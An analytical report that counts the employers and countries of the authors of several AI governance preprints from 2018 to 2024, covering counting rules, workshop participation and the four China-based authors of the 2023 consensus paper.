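# Who writes AI governance preprints: institutions and countries on the author lists, 2018 to 2024

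## The papers and how to count their authors

AI governance is the study and design of the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Between 2018 and 2024, a number of long papers on the subject appeared on arXiv, a free online repository where researchers post their own work. Their authors, often twenty or more per paper, came from universities, AI companies, think tanks and advocacy groups, and made proposals for governments and companies to act on. We call these papers coalition preprints. Each title page lists an employer beside each name, which matters because a plan for regulating AI companies reads differently if some of its authors work for those companies. Any count of these employers depends on a few choices about how to count.

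### arXiv and the preprint

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before or without peer review, in which a journal or conference sends a manuscript to outside experts before accepting it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, says in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that in the 1980s the big physics institutes mailed each week's papers to one another, and only to their friends because of the cost of postage. In the summer of 1991 the physicist Paul Ginsparg wrote scripts that automated the exchange. This became arXiv, which expanded into mathematics, computer science, economics and other fields. In 2026 arXiv left Cornell University and became an independent non-profit.

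Volunteer moderators check that each arXiv submission is on topic and of scholarly interest before it goes online. They do not referee the argument, so a paper's presence on arXiv is weak evidence that it is right. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that a moderator mostly glances at the title and abstract and often knows the people involved, and that established authors usually pass unless something raises a concern.

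Groups with policy proposals likely post them on arXiv for practical reasons. The site charges no fee, and according to its *Submission Guidelines*, a paper received by 2 p.m. Eastern time will generally be online at 8 p.m. that day. Authors can also submit the same paper to a journal, either later or at the same time, as Rutgers University Libraries explain in their guide to the site. One of the papers counted below was posted in October 2023 but did not appear in *Science*, in revised form, until May 2024, which is a long wait for anyone hoping to influence a law under discussion.

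Length is another reason to use arXiv. The 2018 and 2024 papers described below both run past 75 pages, more than most journals would print. arXiv's *Policies for specific content types* lists "very short work" among the things the site typically refuses, but does not list very long work. AI researchers also already read arXiv. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2026) gives a less flattering reason, that people in AI now post ideas "like a cheap patent for priority" before they know they are right. That probably fits technical results better than policy reports. Two of the papers below came out a full year after the workshops that started them, which suggests no rush to claim priority.

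Policy papers have never fit neatly within arXiv's rules. The same content policy lists opinion pieces, workshop summaries and information about political causes among the things arXiv typically turns away. According to The Decoder, moderators nonetheless accepted review articles and position papers (in effect, academic opinion pieces) at their discretion. Since October 2025, computer science papers of both kinds must pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). 404 Media reported that arXiv made the change because of a flood of such papers, which language models had made quick to write. The flood has continued. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, counted 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. The Decoder noted that the 2025 rule exempts research papers on the social impact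 of technology, so whether arXiv would accept a coalition preprint today could depend on how a moderator classified it. All five papers counted here were posted before the rule existed.

### The five papers

- Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed how criminals, states and others might turn AI against digital, physical and political security (26 authors).
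- Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, made ten recommendations for backing AI developers' promises with evidence that outsiders can check (59 authors).
- Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued for safety standards, reporting duties and enforcement aimed at the most capable models (24 authors).
- Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, warned of large-scale harms and loss of human control, and asked big companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use (24 authors). This is the consensus paper, the one with four authors based in China.
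- Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, examined how governments could steer AI through the chips it runs on (19 authors).

These five papers were chosen rather than drawn at random from a list of all AI governance papers, so a percentage worked out from them describes only these title pages and has no margin of error for the field. The papers are also not independent of one another. They have 152 author places but far fewer than 152 people, and Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin each appear on four of the five. A change from one paper to the next may show little more than one circle of colleagues changing jobs or inviting new friends.

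People can be listed as authors for contributions other than writing. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues listed everyone who had contributed "substantive ideas and/or work", which for some meant taking part in a workshop or in continuing discussions. Anderljung and colleagues counted detailed feedback and attendance at a workshop on the draft. Both papers warn that being an author does not mean endorsing everything in the text, and Sastry and colleagues say much the same. A head count gives equal weight to the person who wrote a chapter and the person who commented on it. Weighting authors by their position in the list would not reliably correct this, because the papers order names differently. The 2018 list is ordered by contribution, while *Frontier AI Regulation* alphabetizes its first six names and its other eighteen separately.

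### Four kinds of employer

The counts use four categories of employer. Universities include any institutes within them, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute or Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. AI developers are companies that build general-purpose AI models, which here means OpenAI, Google (with DeepMind), Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere. Anthropic is included for consistency, though none of the five title pages lists it as an employer. Other companies include the security firm Endgame in 2018, the chipmaker Intel in 2020 and the law firm Akin Gump in 2023. Policy institutes are non-profits outside universities, such as think tanks, advocacy groups and funders. They include the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

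An author in any of these four categories can also be labelled "government-adjacent". The label applies to an author who holds an advisory or temporary government post, or who works at a body that does much government-funded research. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, is such a body, so the one RAND author on the 2020 paper is both a policy-institute author and government-adjacent. A professor who advises a ministry would be a university author with the same label. If the label were a separate category, academics who took advisory posts would no longer count as university authors, and the universities' share would appear to fall. Title pages seldom list such posts, so the label needs evidence from elsewhere.

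Some employers are hard to classify. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research group that does work like a think tank's, but it is part of Georgetown University, so it counts as a university under the definition above. Four of the 59 authors on the 2020 paper give CSET as their first affiliation, and moving them would raise the policy institutes' count on that paper from six authors to ten. Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, is easier to classify as a university because all six authors who list it first on that paper also list a Montreal university.

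The Partnership on AI is also hard to classify. It counts as a policy institute under the definition because it is a non-profit, but technology companies founded it, and a reader worried about industry influence might not want its three authors from 2020 put in a different category from Google's. The categories follow an employer's legal form because that is easier to check than its independence.

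Some employers in the same category do very different work. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that works on defence and national security, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) campaigns and goes to court for civil liberties online. Both are non-profits, and both had authors on the 2018 paper. Replacing an author from one with an author from the other would not change the policy-institute share, but the paper would lose a quite different kind of critic. The names of the organisations therefore matter as much as the totals.

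### Three ways to count

Many authors list more than one affiliation, and there are three common ways to handle them.

The main rule here, first-listed affiliation, counts each author once, under the first institution printed beside the name. The shares then add up to 100 percent, and anyone can repeat the count. But the order of institutions may mean little. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, lists OpenAI first and the University of Toronto second on the 2020 paper, while *Frontier AI Regulation* lists Toronto first and OpenAI last. Hadfield therefore counts as a developer author on the first paper and a university author on the second, though both institutions appear each time.

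Under the any-affiliation rule, an author counts in every category of affiliation printed beside their name. This is the right rule for counting authors with any printed tie to a developer. An author with affiliations in two categories counts twice, so the shares can add up to more than 100 percent.

Fractional counting splits each author equally among the affiliations listed. An author with n affiliations, k of them in a given category, adds k/n to that category, and the category's share is the sum of those fractions divided by the number of authors. Cullen O'Keefe, who lists OpenAI and the Institute for Law & AI on the 2024 paper, adds one half to the developers and one half to the policy institutes. Heather Roff, who lists Oxford, Arizona State University and the New America Foundation on the 2018 paper, adds two-thirds to the universities and one-third to the policy institutes. The shares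 add up to 100 percent again, but the equal split is a convention, since a title page doesn't show whether a second affiliation means half a salary or an honorary title.

### A worked example

How much difference does this make? Take the developer share of *Frontier AI Regulation*, with its 24 authors.

Three authors list OpenAI first (Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Miles Brundage) and two list Google DeepMind (Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho). Counting only those two companies as AI labs gives five authors. The definition above also includes Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Sara Hooker of Cohere For AI, Cohere's research lab, which makes seven. Hadfield lists OpenAI third, after Toronto and the Vector Institute, which adds an eighth author under the any-affiliation rule and a third of an author under fractional counting. Yonadav Shavit's affiliation on the title page is Harvard, but according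 to a footnote, Shavit did the work as an independent contractor for OpenAI. None of the three rules counts that contract, because it isn't listed as an affiliation, though it is arguably a closer tie to the paper than a third-listed employer. Adding Shavit by hand brings the any-affiliation count to nine.

| Who counts as a developer author | Authors | Share of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind only, first-listed | 5 | 21% |
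| Microsoft and Cohere For AI as well, first-listed | 7 | 29% |
| The same four companies, fractional counting | 7.33 | 31% |
| The same four companies, any affiliation | 8 | 33% |
| The same, plus the OpenAI contractor | 9 | 38% |

The developers supplied five authors (about a fifth) or nine (nearly two-fifths), depending on how one counts the names on the same page. Both counts are defensible. About half of the gap comes from deciding which companies are developers, and the other half from deciding which ties to them count. The main rule gives seven authors, or 29 percent. A critic of industry influence could fairly prefer nine, and someone who wanted to play that influence down would probably choose five.

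The example also shows how coarse the shares are. On a paper with 24 authors, each person accounts for about four percentage points, so a five-point difference between two such papers can depend on whether one person accepted an invitation. Each person accounts for less than two points on a paper with 59 authors. The choice of counting rule does not change the developer count for the 2018 paper, because its three OpenAI authors list no other employer.

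### Where an employer is, and where an author is from

The same title pages allow a count by country, but they list only institutions and sometimes places, not citizenship, birthplace or residence. The consensus paper lists Mila and the Université de Montréal beside Sören Mindermann, so Mindermann counts under Canada, whatever Mindermann's nationality. Similarly, a Canadian teaching in Beijing would count under China. The accurate description of the paper's four authors at Chinese universities is therefore "based in China". All four may well be Chinese, but the title page does not show this.

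Company affiliations can also be hard to assign to a country. Google DeepMind has offices in several countries, and *Frontier AI Regulation* lists it without a city. An author's country also depends on the counting rule. By first-listed affiliation, Hadfield counts toward the United States in 2020, through OpenAI, and toward Canada in 2023, through Toronto, a change that could occur even if Hadfield had not moved.

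## Title pages from 2018 to 2024

Almost all of the five papers have a different mix of first-listed author affiliations. In one paper, 96 percent of authors listed a university first, compared with 25 percent in another from the same year.

Five hand-picked papers are a small set, so this section adds three more as a check. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing AI models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and deception. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketched four kinds of international body, including one that would set safety standards and possibly monitor compliance. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examined models whose weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, anyone can download. It found that existing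 research was not good enough to show how much danger such releases add to what people can already do with other tools.

| Paper | Authors | University | AI developer | Policy institute | Other company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | 26 | 17 (65%) | 3 (12%) | 4 (15%) | 2 (8%) |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | 59 | 35 (59%) | 15 (25%) | 6 (10%) | 3 (5%) |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | 24 | 6 (25%) | 7 (29%) | 9 (38%) | 2 (8%) |
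| Bengio and colleagues, 2023 (consensus paper) | 24 | 23 (96%) | 0 | 1 (4%) | 0 |
| Sastry and colleagues, 2024 | 19 | 9 (47%) | 5 (26%) | 5 (26%) | 0 |
| *Added as a check* | | | | | |
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | 21 | 4 (19%) | 13 (62%) | 4 (19%) | 0 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2023 | 11 | 7 (64%) | 4 (36%) | 0 | 0 |
| Kapoor and colleagues, 2024 | 25 | 14 (56%) | 1 (4%) | 7 (28%) | 3 (12%) |

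If CSET were counted as a policy institute, the 2020 row would read 31, 15, 10 and 3. The consensus paper's row describes the October 2023 version. In the last row, Meta counts as a developer because it builds general-purpose models.

Among the original five papers, the developers' share roughly doubled between 2018 and 2020, then stayed about the same on *Frontier AI Regulation* and the 2024 paper about computing power. Policy institutes had their largest share on *Frontier AI Regulation*. But the consensus paper, posted later in 2023, had no author who listed a developer first, so there is no single trend.

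### 2018: British academics and American practitioners

The 2018 report on malicious use has 26 authors, 17 of them from universities. Eleven of those 17 came from two research centres, seven from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and four from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Both centres studied threats to humanity's long-term survival, so the university authors were a narrower academic group than the word "university" suggests.

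The authors divide evenly by country, with 13 at British institutions and 13 at American ones. All 13 in Britain worked at universities, 12 at Oxford or Cambridge and one at Bath. Only four of the 13 in the United States did, at Stanford, Yale, American University and the University of Louisville. The other nine were at OpenAI (three), CNAS (two), the security firm Endgame (two), EFF (one) and Open Philanthropy (one), so a list with fewer Americans would probably also have had fewer security practitioners and campaigners.

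In *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, Jessica Cussins (2018) described the report as the work of 26 authors from 14 institutions. She does not list the institutions, but the title page also gives 14 if Oxford and Cambridge count once each and second affiliations are included.

Some of these institutions publicly backed a paper as well as supplying authors. Brundage and colleagues put the names of EFF, CNAS and OpenAI on the cover, beside the two universities and their centres. EFF, which supplied only one author, announced that it was "co-releasing" the report and said it was interested because computers are too insecure to be a good platform for important AI systems. OpenAI described almost a year of work with the two centres, CNAS, EFF and others in *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018). The later papers show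 no similar backing, and both Anderljung and colleagues and Sastry and colleagues state that an author's presence does not imply endorsement by the author's employer. The EFF author in 2018 is therefore better evidence of an employer's views than a think-tank author in 2023 is.

EFF's announcement also lists OpenAI, in a footnote, among the other "academic and civil society organizations" behind the report. This was reasonable in February 2018, when OpenAI was still a non-profit. Classifying employers purely by their legal form at the time would move OpenAI's three authors to the policy institutes and leave no developers on the 2018 list. The table counts OpenAI as a developer throughout, which makes the later rise look smaller than it would under that rule.

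### Who came to Oxford and who became an author

The 2018 report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, which Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin chaired. An appendix to the report describes the workshop and lists all 36 participants with their employers, so readers can see which of them became authors.

The first day opened with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics. Participants then split into groups to work through possible attacks and, later, possible defences. On the second day, a smaller group agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on which measures seemed useful and tractable. The results guided the writing. Brundage, Avin and others then drafted the report and sent it to everyone who had attended and to other experts. People not listed as authors could therefore have influenced the text at several points.

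Sixteen of the 36 workshop participants became authors. Ten more authors, who had not attended, joined later. Five came from the Future of Humanity Institute or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had organised the workshop with a third centre. The other five included the second of the two CNAS authors and both Endgame authors, who brought working security expertise.

Three people from DeepMind, one from Google and one from Microsoft attended the workshop, but none of them is an author. The appendix doesn't explain why. They may have been too busy, disagreed with the draft, or worked under company rules that made it difficult to sign a policy report.

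The gap affects the comparison with later years. If only those five had joined the author list, developers would have supplied 8 of 31 authors, or 26 percent, about the same as in 2020. That assumption is generous, since 15 other participants did not become authors either. If all 20 had joined, the developers' share would have been 8 of 46, or 17 percent. In either case, part of the rise after 2018 reflects who was willing or able to sign, since staff of the big companies were already participating in 2017.

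Some workshop participants thought that the greatest threat from AI was the concentration of power in a few organisations. The authors recorded this view but limited the report to deliberate misuse. The workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the people who held this view became authors.

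### 2020: a quarter of the authors from two companies

The 2020 report on trustworthy AI development has 59 authors, more than twice as many as any other paper in the table. Ten give OpenAI as their first affiliation, and five give Google. OpenAI is tied for the largest group with Oxford, which also has ten, counting the Future of Humanity Institute. The Partnership on AI put the number of institutions at more than 26 in *PAI Researchers Co-author Multistakeholder Report on Improving Verifiability in AI Development*.

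The paper covers how outsiders could check what AI developers say about their own systems. Several of its recommendations are for developers to carry out, such as sharing information about accidents or paying people who find flaws. People at two of these companies therefore helped decide what outsiders should ask of them. A reader may see that as a conflict of interest, or as a sign that the proposals were practical enough for a company to carry out. OpenAI said in its announcement that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms, which gives the second reading some support but does not show that it adopted them.

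OpenAI's role in the report was also larger than its 17 percent share of the names. Of the five joint lead authors, two list OpenAI and two were at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The fifth, Jasmine Wang, lists Mila and McGill University but did part of the work while at OpenAI.

The policy institutes' six authors came from the Partnership on AI (three), CNAS (two) and RAND (one). EFF has no author on this paper, though Peter Eckersley, who was listed under EFF in 2018, appears under the Partnership on AI. A reader checking whether a digital-rights campaign stood behind the proposals would therefore reach different conclusions from the two title pages, even if Eckersley's own views had not changed.

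This report also began with a workshop, held in San Francisco in April 2019, but a much smaller share of its authors had attended. Brundage and colleagues name 35 attendees, without their employers, and 14 of them became authors. The other 45 authors, about three-quarters of the total, had not attended, compared with 10 of 26 for the 2018 report. All three authors from the Partnership on AI had attended, but neither of the two from CNAS nor any of the five from Google had.

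Developers were well represented among the authors from the start. Four of the 14 authors who attended the workshop list a developer first (29 percent), as do 11 of the 45 who did not (24 percent). These figures do not suggest that the organisers raised the developers' share by adding company staff later.

Brundage and colleagues are unusually frank about who was missing from their workshop. Fewer than a third of the participants were women, and the authors also wanted more people of colour, more disabled people, more people from low-income communities, and more variety in geography, politics, philosophy and religion. After a first round of writing, they looked for new authors whose expertise would complement that of the participants. When gaps remained, they gradually narrowed the report, especially after comments from outside reviewers. It had started as a study of trust in AI development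 as a whole, and they limited it to claims that someone can check, in order to "stay in our lane".

The makeup of the paper's 59-person author list helped determine what it covered. Experts drafted the subsections on the mechanisms they knew, and the authors say they concentrated on safety, security, fairness and privacy because of their own backgrounds. The recommendations might well have covered different topics if the list had included more labour organisers or competition lawyers.

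### 2023: policy institutes, rival labs and a list without developers

*Frontier AI Regulation* is the only one of the eight papers whose largest group of authors came from policy institutes. These nine authors came from seven organisations: three from GovAI and one each from CNAS, the Brookings Institution, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, the Andrew W. Marshall Foundation and the Collective Intelligence Project. Counting second affiliations would give CNAS two authors, because Markus Anderljung lists it after GovAI. Another seven authors came from four developers. The only other authors from outside universities were two lawyers from the firm Akin Gump.

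Much of the policy institutes' lead depends on GovAI, which began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became an independent non-profit in 2021. If its three authors still counted as Oxford staff, the paper would have nine university authors, seven from developers and six from policy institutes, and universities would be the largest group. So the shift from universities to policy institutes is partly a change in the legal status of a group that did similar work before and after. That doesn't explain all of the shift, because Brookings and the other organisations, except CNAS, had no first-listed authors on the 2018 or 2020 papers.

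Universities had an even smaller role in leading the work. Anderljung and colleagues mark six authors as having made a significant contribution, such as convening the group or setting the paper's direction. Three of them list a developer first and three list a policy institute, although one of the latter, Anton Korinek of Brookings, lists the University of Virginia second. The six authors who list a university first are all among the other 18.

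In its acknowledgements, *Frontier AI Regulation* thanks people not listed on its title page, including Rishi Bommasani and Peter Cihon, for feedback and input. Both later co-wrote the 2024 paper on open models with Kapoor and colleagues. Detailed feedback could also qualify someone as an author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, so there was little difference between being thanked and being listed. The acknowledgements do not record whether the group offered Bommasani and Cihon a place on the list, or what they thought of the draft.

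Developers had a much larger share of the author list on Shevlane and colleagues' paper. They employed 13 of the 21 authors: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Employees of these competing companies agreed in public that worrying test results should delay or stop the training of a model. But nearly half of the names, including the first two, came from Google DeepMind. Without those ten, developers employed 3 of the remaining 11 authors, or 27 percent, which is close to their share on *Frontier AI Regulation*.

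Company staff have a practical reason to write about this subject. Shevlane and colleagues call for outside researchers and auditors, but argue that nothing can replace testing by the developer, because its researchers know how they built the model and have fuller access to it than outsiders do. The authors best placed to describe that testing therefore work for the companies that would have to run it and publish the results.

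Ho and colleagues had a shorter and more academic author list. Seven of the 11 authors list a university first, three list Google DeepMind and one lists OpenAI. Gillian Hadfield, one of the seven, also lists OpenAI, marked "independent contractor", after the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists Hadfield's OpenAI affiliation without this detail.

That paper has no policy-institute authors only because Robert Trager lists Oxford first and GovAI second. On *Frontier AI Regulation* he lists GovAI first and the University of California, Los Angeles second, so he counts as a policy-institute author there. Divya Siddarth counts as a university author on the paper about model evaluation, where Oxford comes before the Collective Intelligence Project, and as a policy-institute author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, where Oxford does not appear. All three papers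 date from 2023. If Trager and Siddarth had both listed a university first on *Frontier AI Regulation*, the policy institutes would have had seven authors there, the same number as the developers.

The consensus paper had 24 authors in October 2023, and 23 of them list a university first. The other, Ashwin Acharya, was then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Papers on closely related risks that year had 0, 29, 36 and 62 percent of their authors at AI developers, so it makes little sense to describe a typical author list for 2023.

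### 2024: two papers from separate circles

The two papers from February 2024 appeared 13 days apart and have no authors in common.

The paper on computing power has authors from fewer organisations than its even spread in the table suggests. All five developer authors were at OpenAI. Four of the five policy-institute authors were at GovAI, and the fifth, George Gor, was at the ILINA Program, a research group in Kenya. CNAS, which had authors on the 2018 and 2020 papers and on *Frontier AI Regulation*, has none here, and neither does EFF. The paper is about governing AI through chips, but no author lists a chipmaker as an affiliation. The 2020 report, which dealt with hardware in only one of its three main parts, had an author from Intel.

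Sastry and colleagues mark eight authors as primary, meaning that they contributed most to the paper's direction and content. Three of the eight list OpenAI first, three list GovAI, one lists the University of Cambridge and one lists the University of Toronto. Universities account for a quarter of the primary authors, compared with nearly half of all the authors.

The authors examine a dozen mechanisms, from a registry of AI chips to physical limits on how chips connect to each other, and say they vary significantly in which of these, if any, they would want. Two of them may have disagreed with each other about the main policy question more than either disagreed with someone who was not an author.

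The paper by Kapoor and colleagues has a largely different author list. Five of the 25 authors are from Stanford and three are from Princeton. One is from the Institute for Advanced Study, which is independent, but the table counts it with the universities because it does academic research. No author lists OpenAI, Google or Anthropic as an employer.

Two of the seven policy-institute authors came from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington group that works on civil liberties online. It is the closest counterpart to EFF on any of the seven later papers. Civil-liberties groups still appeared on AI governance papers after 2018, but here they worked with a different set of institutions.

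The two coalitions disagreed about the spread of powerful models. Anderljung and colleagues gave its rapid pace as one of three reasons for regulating the models' developers. Kapoor and colleagues credited open models with letting more people decide how AI behaves and with making outside scrutiny easier. They also cited the 2018 report among the works warning that downloadable models could help malicious users.

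The developer column counts only one author on this list, Joelle Pineau of Meta, and misses some of the commercial interests. Six more authors came from GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla AI, the Open Source Initiative and EleutherAI (two), which, like Meta, build, host or promote open software or open models. With Pineau, they made up 7 of the 25 authors, or 28 percent, almost the same as the developers' 29 percent of *Frontier AI Regulation*. On both papers, more than a quarter of the authors worked for organisations that the policy under discussion would directly affect.

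The classification is also less certain here than elsewhere. Microsoft owns GitHub, while Hugging Face and the non-profit EleutherAI have both helped build general-purpose models. Counting their four authors as developers would raise the developers' share from 4 to 20 percent.

### How far the pattern depends on the choice of papers

When authors are pooled by year, the trend in the developers' share depends on which papers are included. With the original five papers, the share is 12 percent in 2018, 25 percent in 2020, 15 percent in 2023 and 26 percent in 2024. With all eight, the figures are 12, 25, 30 and 14 percent, so 2023 changes from a dip to the peak and 2024 from the highest point to nearly the lowest. Someone could therefore choose which papers to leave out to show either that companies were taking over AI governance research or that they were withdrawing from it.

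Five of the seven papers published after 2018 have a larger developer share than the 2018 report, at least a quarter in each case. The exceptions are the consensus paper and the paper on open models.

OpenAI employed 21 of the 30 developer authors on the original five papers, including all of those in 2018 and 2024. Without OpenAI's authors, the developers' share would be zero in both of those years, 10 percent in 2020 and 19 percent on *Frontier AI Regulation*. The developers' share may therefore largely reflect OpenAI hiring people who write this kind of paper, rather than the industry as a whole joining the field.

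Two of the three added papers share most of their authors with the original five, so they do not provide an independent check. Twelve of the 21 authors on the model evaluation paper also appear on at least one of the original five, as do 7 of the 11 on the international institutions paper. Only two of the 25 authors on the open-models paper, Peter Henderson and Dawn Song, appear on any of the original five. That makes it the most informative of the three additions, and it also has the smallest share of authors from developers.

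Lead authorship changed more clearly than the full author lists did. Both corresponding authors in 2018 were at universities, as were three of the five lead authors in 2020. None of the six leading authors on *Frontier AI Regulation* listed a university first, and in 2024 two of the eight primary authors did. These labels do not mean quite the same thing on each paper, and the consensus paper, which has 23 university authors, does not fit the pattern. Still, in the series by Brundage, Avin and their collaborators, academics went from leading the work to mostly contributing to work that others led.

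### Three countries

The mix of countries hardly changed. The seven papers other than the consensus paper have 185 author places. If each organisation counts under the country of its headquarters, 180 of these places belong to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and one each belongs to France, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Kenya and Australia.

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues asked for more geographic diversity and noted that Western academics and technology company employees had written many of the existing AI principles, which might not represent humanity as a whole. They cited the Beijing AI Principles as a non-Western example, but their report's author list included no institution in China.

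The gap is most striking in the paper on international institutions, where Ho and colleagues discuss bodies that might one day monitor compliance with AI agreements and acknowledge that monitoring would be very difficult across major geopolitical divides. All 11 authors worked for organisations in the same three countries. Of the eight papers, only the consensus paper has any authors at Chinese institutions.

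## The 2023 consensus paper and its four authors from China

Authors at Chinese institutions made up a sixth of the author list when the consensus paper came out on 24 October 2023. The table gives the location of each author's first-listed affiliation in that version and in the revised version that *Science* published on 20 May 2024.

| Country | October 2023 | May 2024 | Institutions in October 2023 |
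|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 6 | 6 | University of Toronto (4), Mila, University of British Columbia |
| United States | 6 | 7 | University of California, Berkeley (4), Princeton, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 5 | Oxford (4), Cambridge |
| China | 4 | 4 | Tsinghua University (3), East China University of Political Science and Law |
| Israel | 2 | 2 | Hebrew University of Jerusalem (2) |
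| Germany | 1 | 1 | University of Freiburg |
| Total | 24 | 25 | |

Sören Mindermann has affiliations in both Canada and Britain, so the totals for those countries depend on which is counted. The table uses Oxford, which the May 2024 version prints first. Using the Montreal affiliations instead, as the earlier illustration of the counting rule did, would give Canada seven authors and Britain four, with China still at four.

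The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Ashwin Acharya worked in 2023, counts as American. According to IAPS, it answers to the board of Rethink Priorities, a California-based non-profit that also runs the institute's operations. A more recent Idealist listing, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, gives its location as Washington, DC.

Three of the four authors in China were at Tsinghua, in Beijing, so the paper drew on a narrow part of Chinese expertise. Its selection from other countries was about as narrow. Four of the six authors in Canada were at Toronto, four of the six in the United States were at Berkeley, and four of the five in Britain were at Oxford. Whoever put the list together seems to have started with a few departments in each country.

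Canada, the United States and Britain still supplied 17 of the 24 authors, or 71 percent, though this was lower than their 97 percent share on the other seven papers. No author's first-listed institution was in Africa, Latin America, India or Japan.

An announcement on the website of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, described Bengio and colleagues as experts "from the US, China, EU, UK, and other countries". This list doesn't reflect the number of authors from each place. Canada, which ties with the United States for the most authors in the table, falls under "other countries", while the EU is named although it has only one author, a professor in Freiburg. In the May 2024 version, Bengio and colleagues name the same four, China, the US, the EU and the UK, as key players among the governments working on advanced AI. Whoever wrote the announcement probably named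 the places whose governments readers would care about.

### Who the four were

The information below about the four authors' jobs comes mainly from Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter issue published shortly after the paper appeared. Concordia is a Beijing organisation that promotes exchanges between Chinese and foreign experts on AI safety, so it had a reason to present the four as important, but the jobs they held are easy to check.

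Andrew Yao was dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He is listed third, after Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have also won it, so the order near the top probably reflects fame more than each person's contribution to the writing. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe the Yao Class, the undergraduate programme named after him, as a feeder for some of China's leading AI start-ups. They also mention a public letter from 2024 in which President Xi Jinping praised Yao's scientific work. Because of its date, the letter is better evidence of Yao's later standing than of his position when he signed the paper.

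Ya-Qin Zhang was dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He had previously been president of Baidu, the Chinese search company, and before that a senior executive at Microsoft. Of the four, he had the closest links to companies that build AI models, but the title page lists only his Tsinghua affiliation.

Xue Lan, listed on the paper as Lan Xue, is a public policy scholar who was dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and of Schwarzman College, whose master's programme draws about 80 percent of its students from outside China. Three months before the paper appeared, Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, named Xue among four particularly notable scholars in the country's debates on AI governance and singled out his institute for its reports on how other countries govern algorithms.

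Gao Qiqi (listed as Qiqi Gao on the paper) was the only one of the four outside Tsinghua. He is a political scientist who headed the Institute of Political Science at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. According to an author note from the Dutch bookseller Donner, he also directed the university's institute for AI and big data.

The three Tsinghua authors had ties beyond their shared employer. According to Tsinghua University's Chinese-language announcement of the *Science* version (2024), Yao chaired the academic committee of Xue's governance institute, and Zhang was a member. Yao and Zhang had also convened a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists with Bengio and Stuart Russell in autumn 2023. The three are therefore unlikely to have decided to sign entirely independently, and counting them as three separate Chinese endorsements probably overstates the breadth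 of support.

None of the four represented a Chinese AI company or ministry. Their Western co-authors did not represent companies or ministries either, though several had outside company roles that the title page omits. Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, about a week after the paper came out. Concordia AI reported that Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, spoke there, that Alibaba and Tencent sent representatives, and that China signed the summit's declaration. The declaration is much better evidence of the Chinese state's position in autumn 2023 than the consensus paper.

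Other senior people in China were also writing about these risks. Six days after the consensus paper, a team that included several heads of Chinese laboratories posted a long survey of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. None of the senior researchers whom Concordia picked out from that survey had signed the consensus paper. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had briefed the UN Security Council on AI that July, was not an author either. Some of these people may have been invited and declined, or the organisers may never have asked them.

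### The ministry's expert committee

Xue and Gao both sat on the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, which advises China's Ministry of Science and Technology. The title page does not mention this formal link to the state.

The ministry created the committee in March 2019. Its tasks, according to Xue, who chaired it, were to research policy recommendations and to identify areas for international cooperation. The Washington think tank New America (2019), in *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'*, listed seven members. Five were academics, including Zeng, and the other two came from the online retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition company Megvii. The committee thus had company members, which the Chinese group on the consensus paper did not. (Donner's note on Gao gives eight members, so the committee may have grown.)

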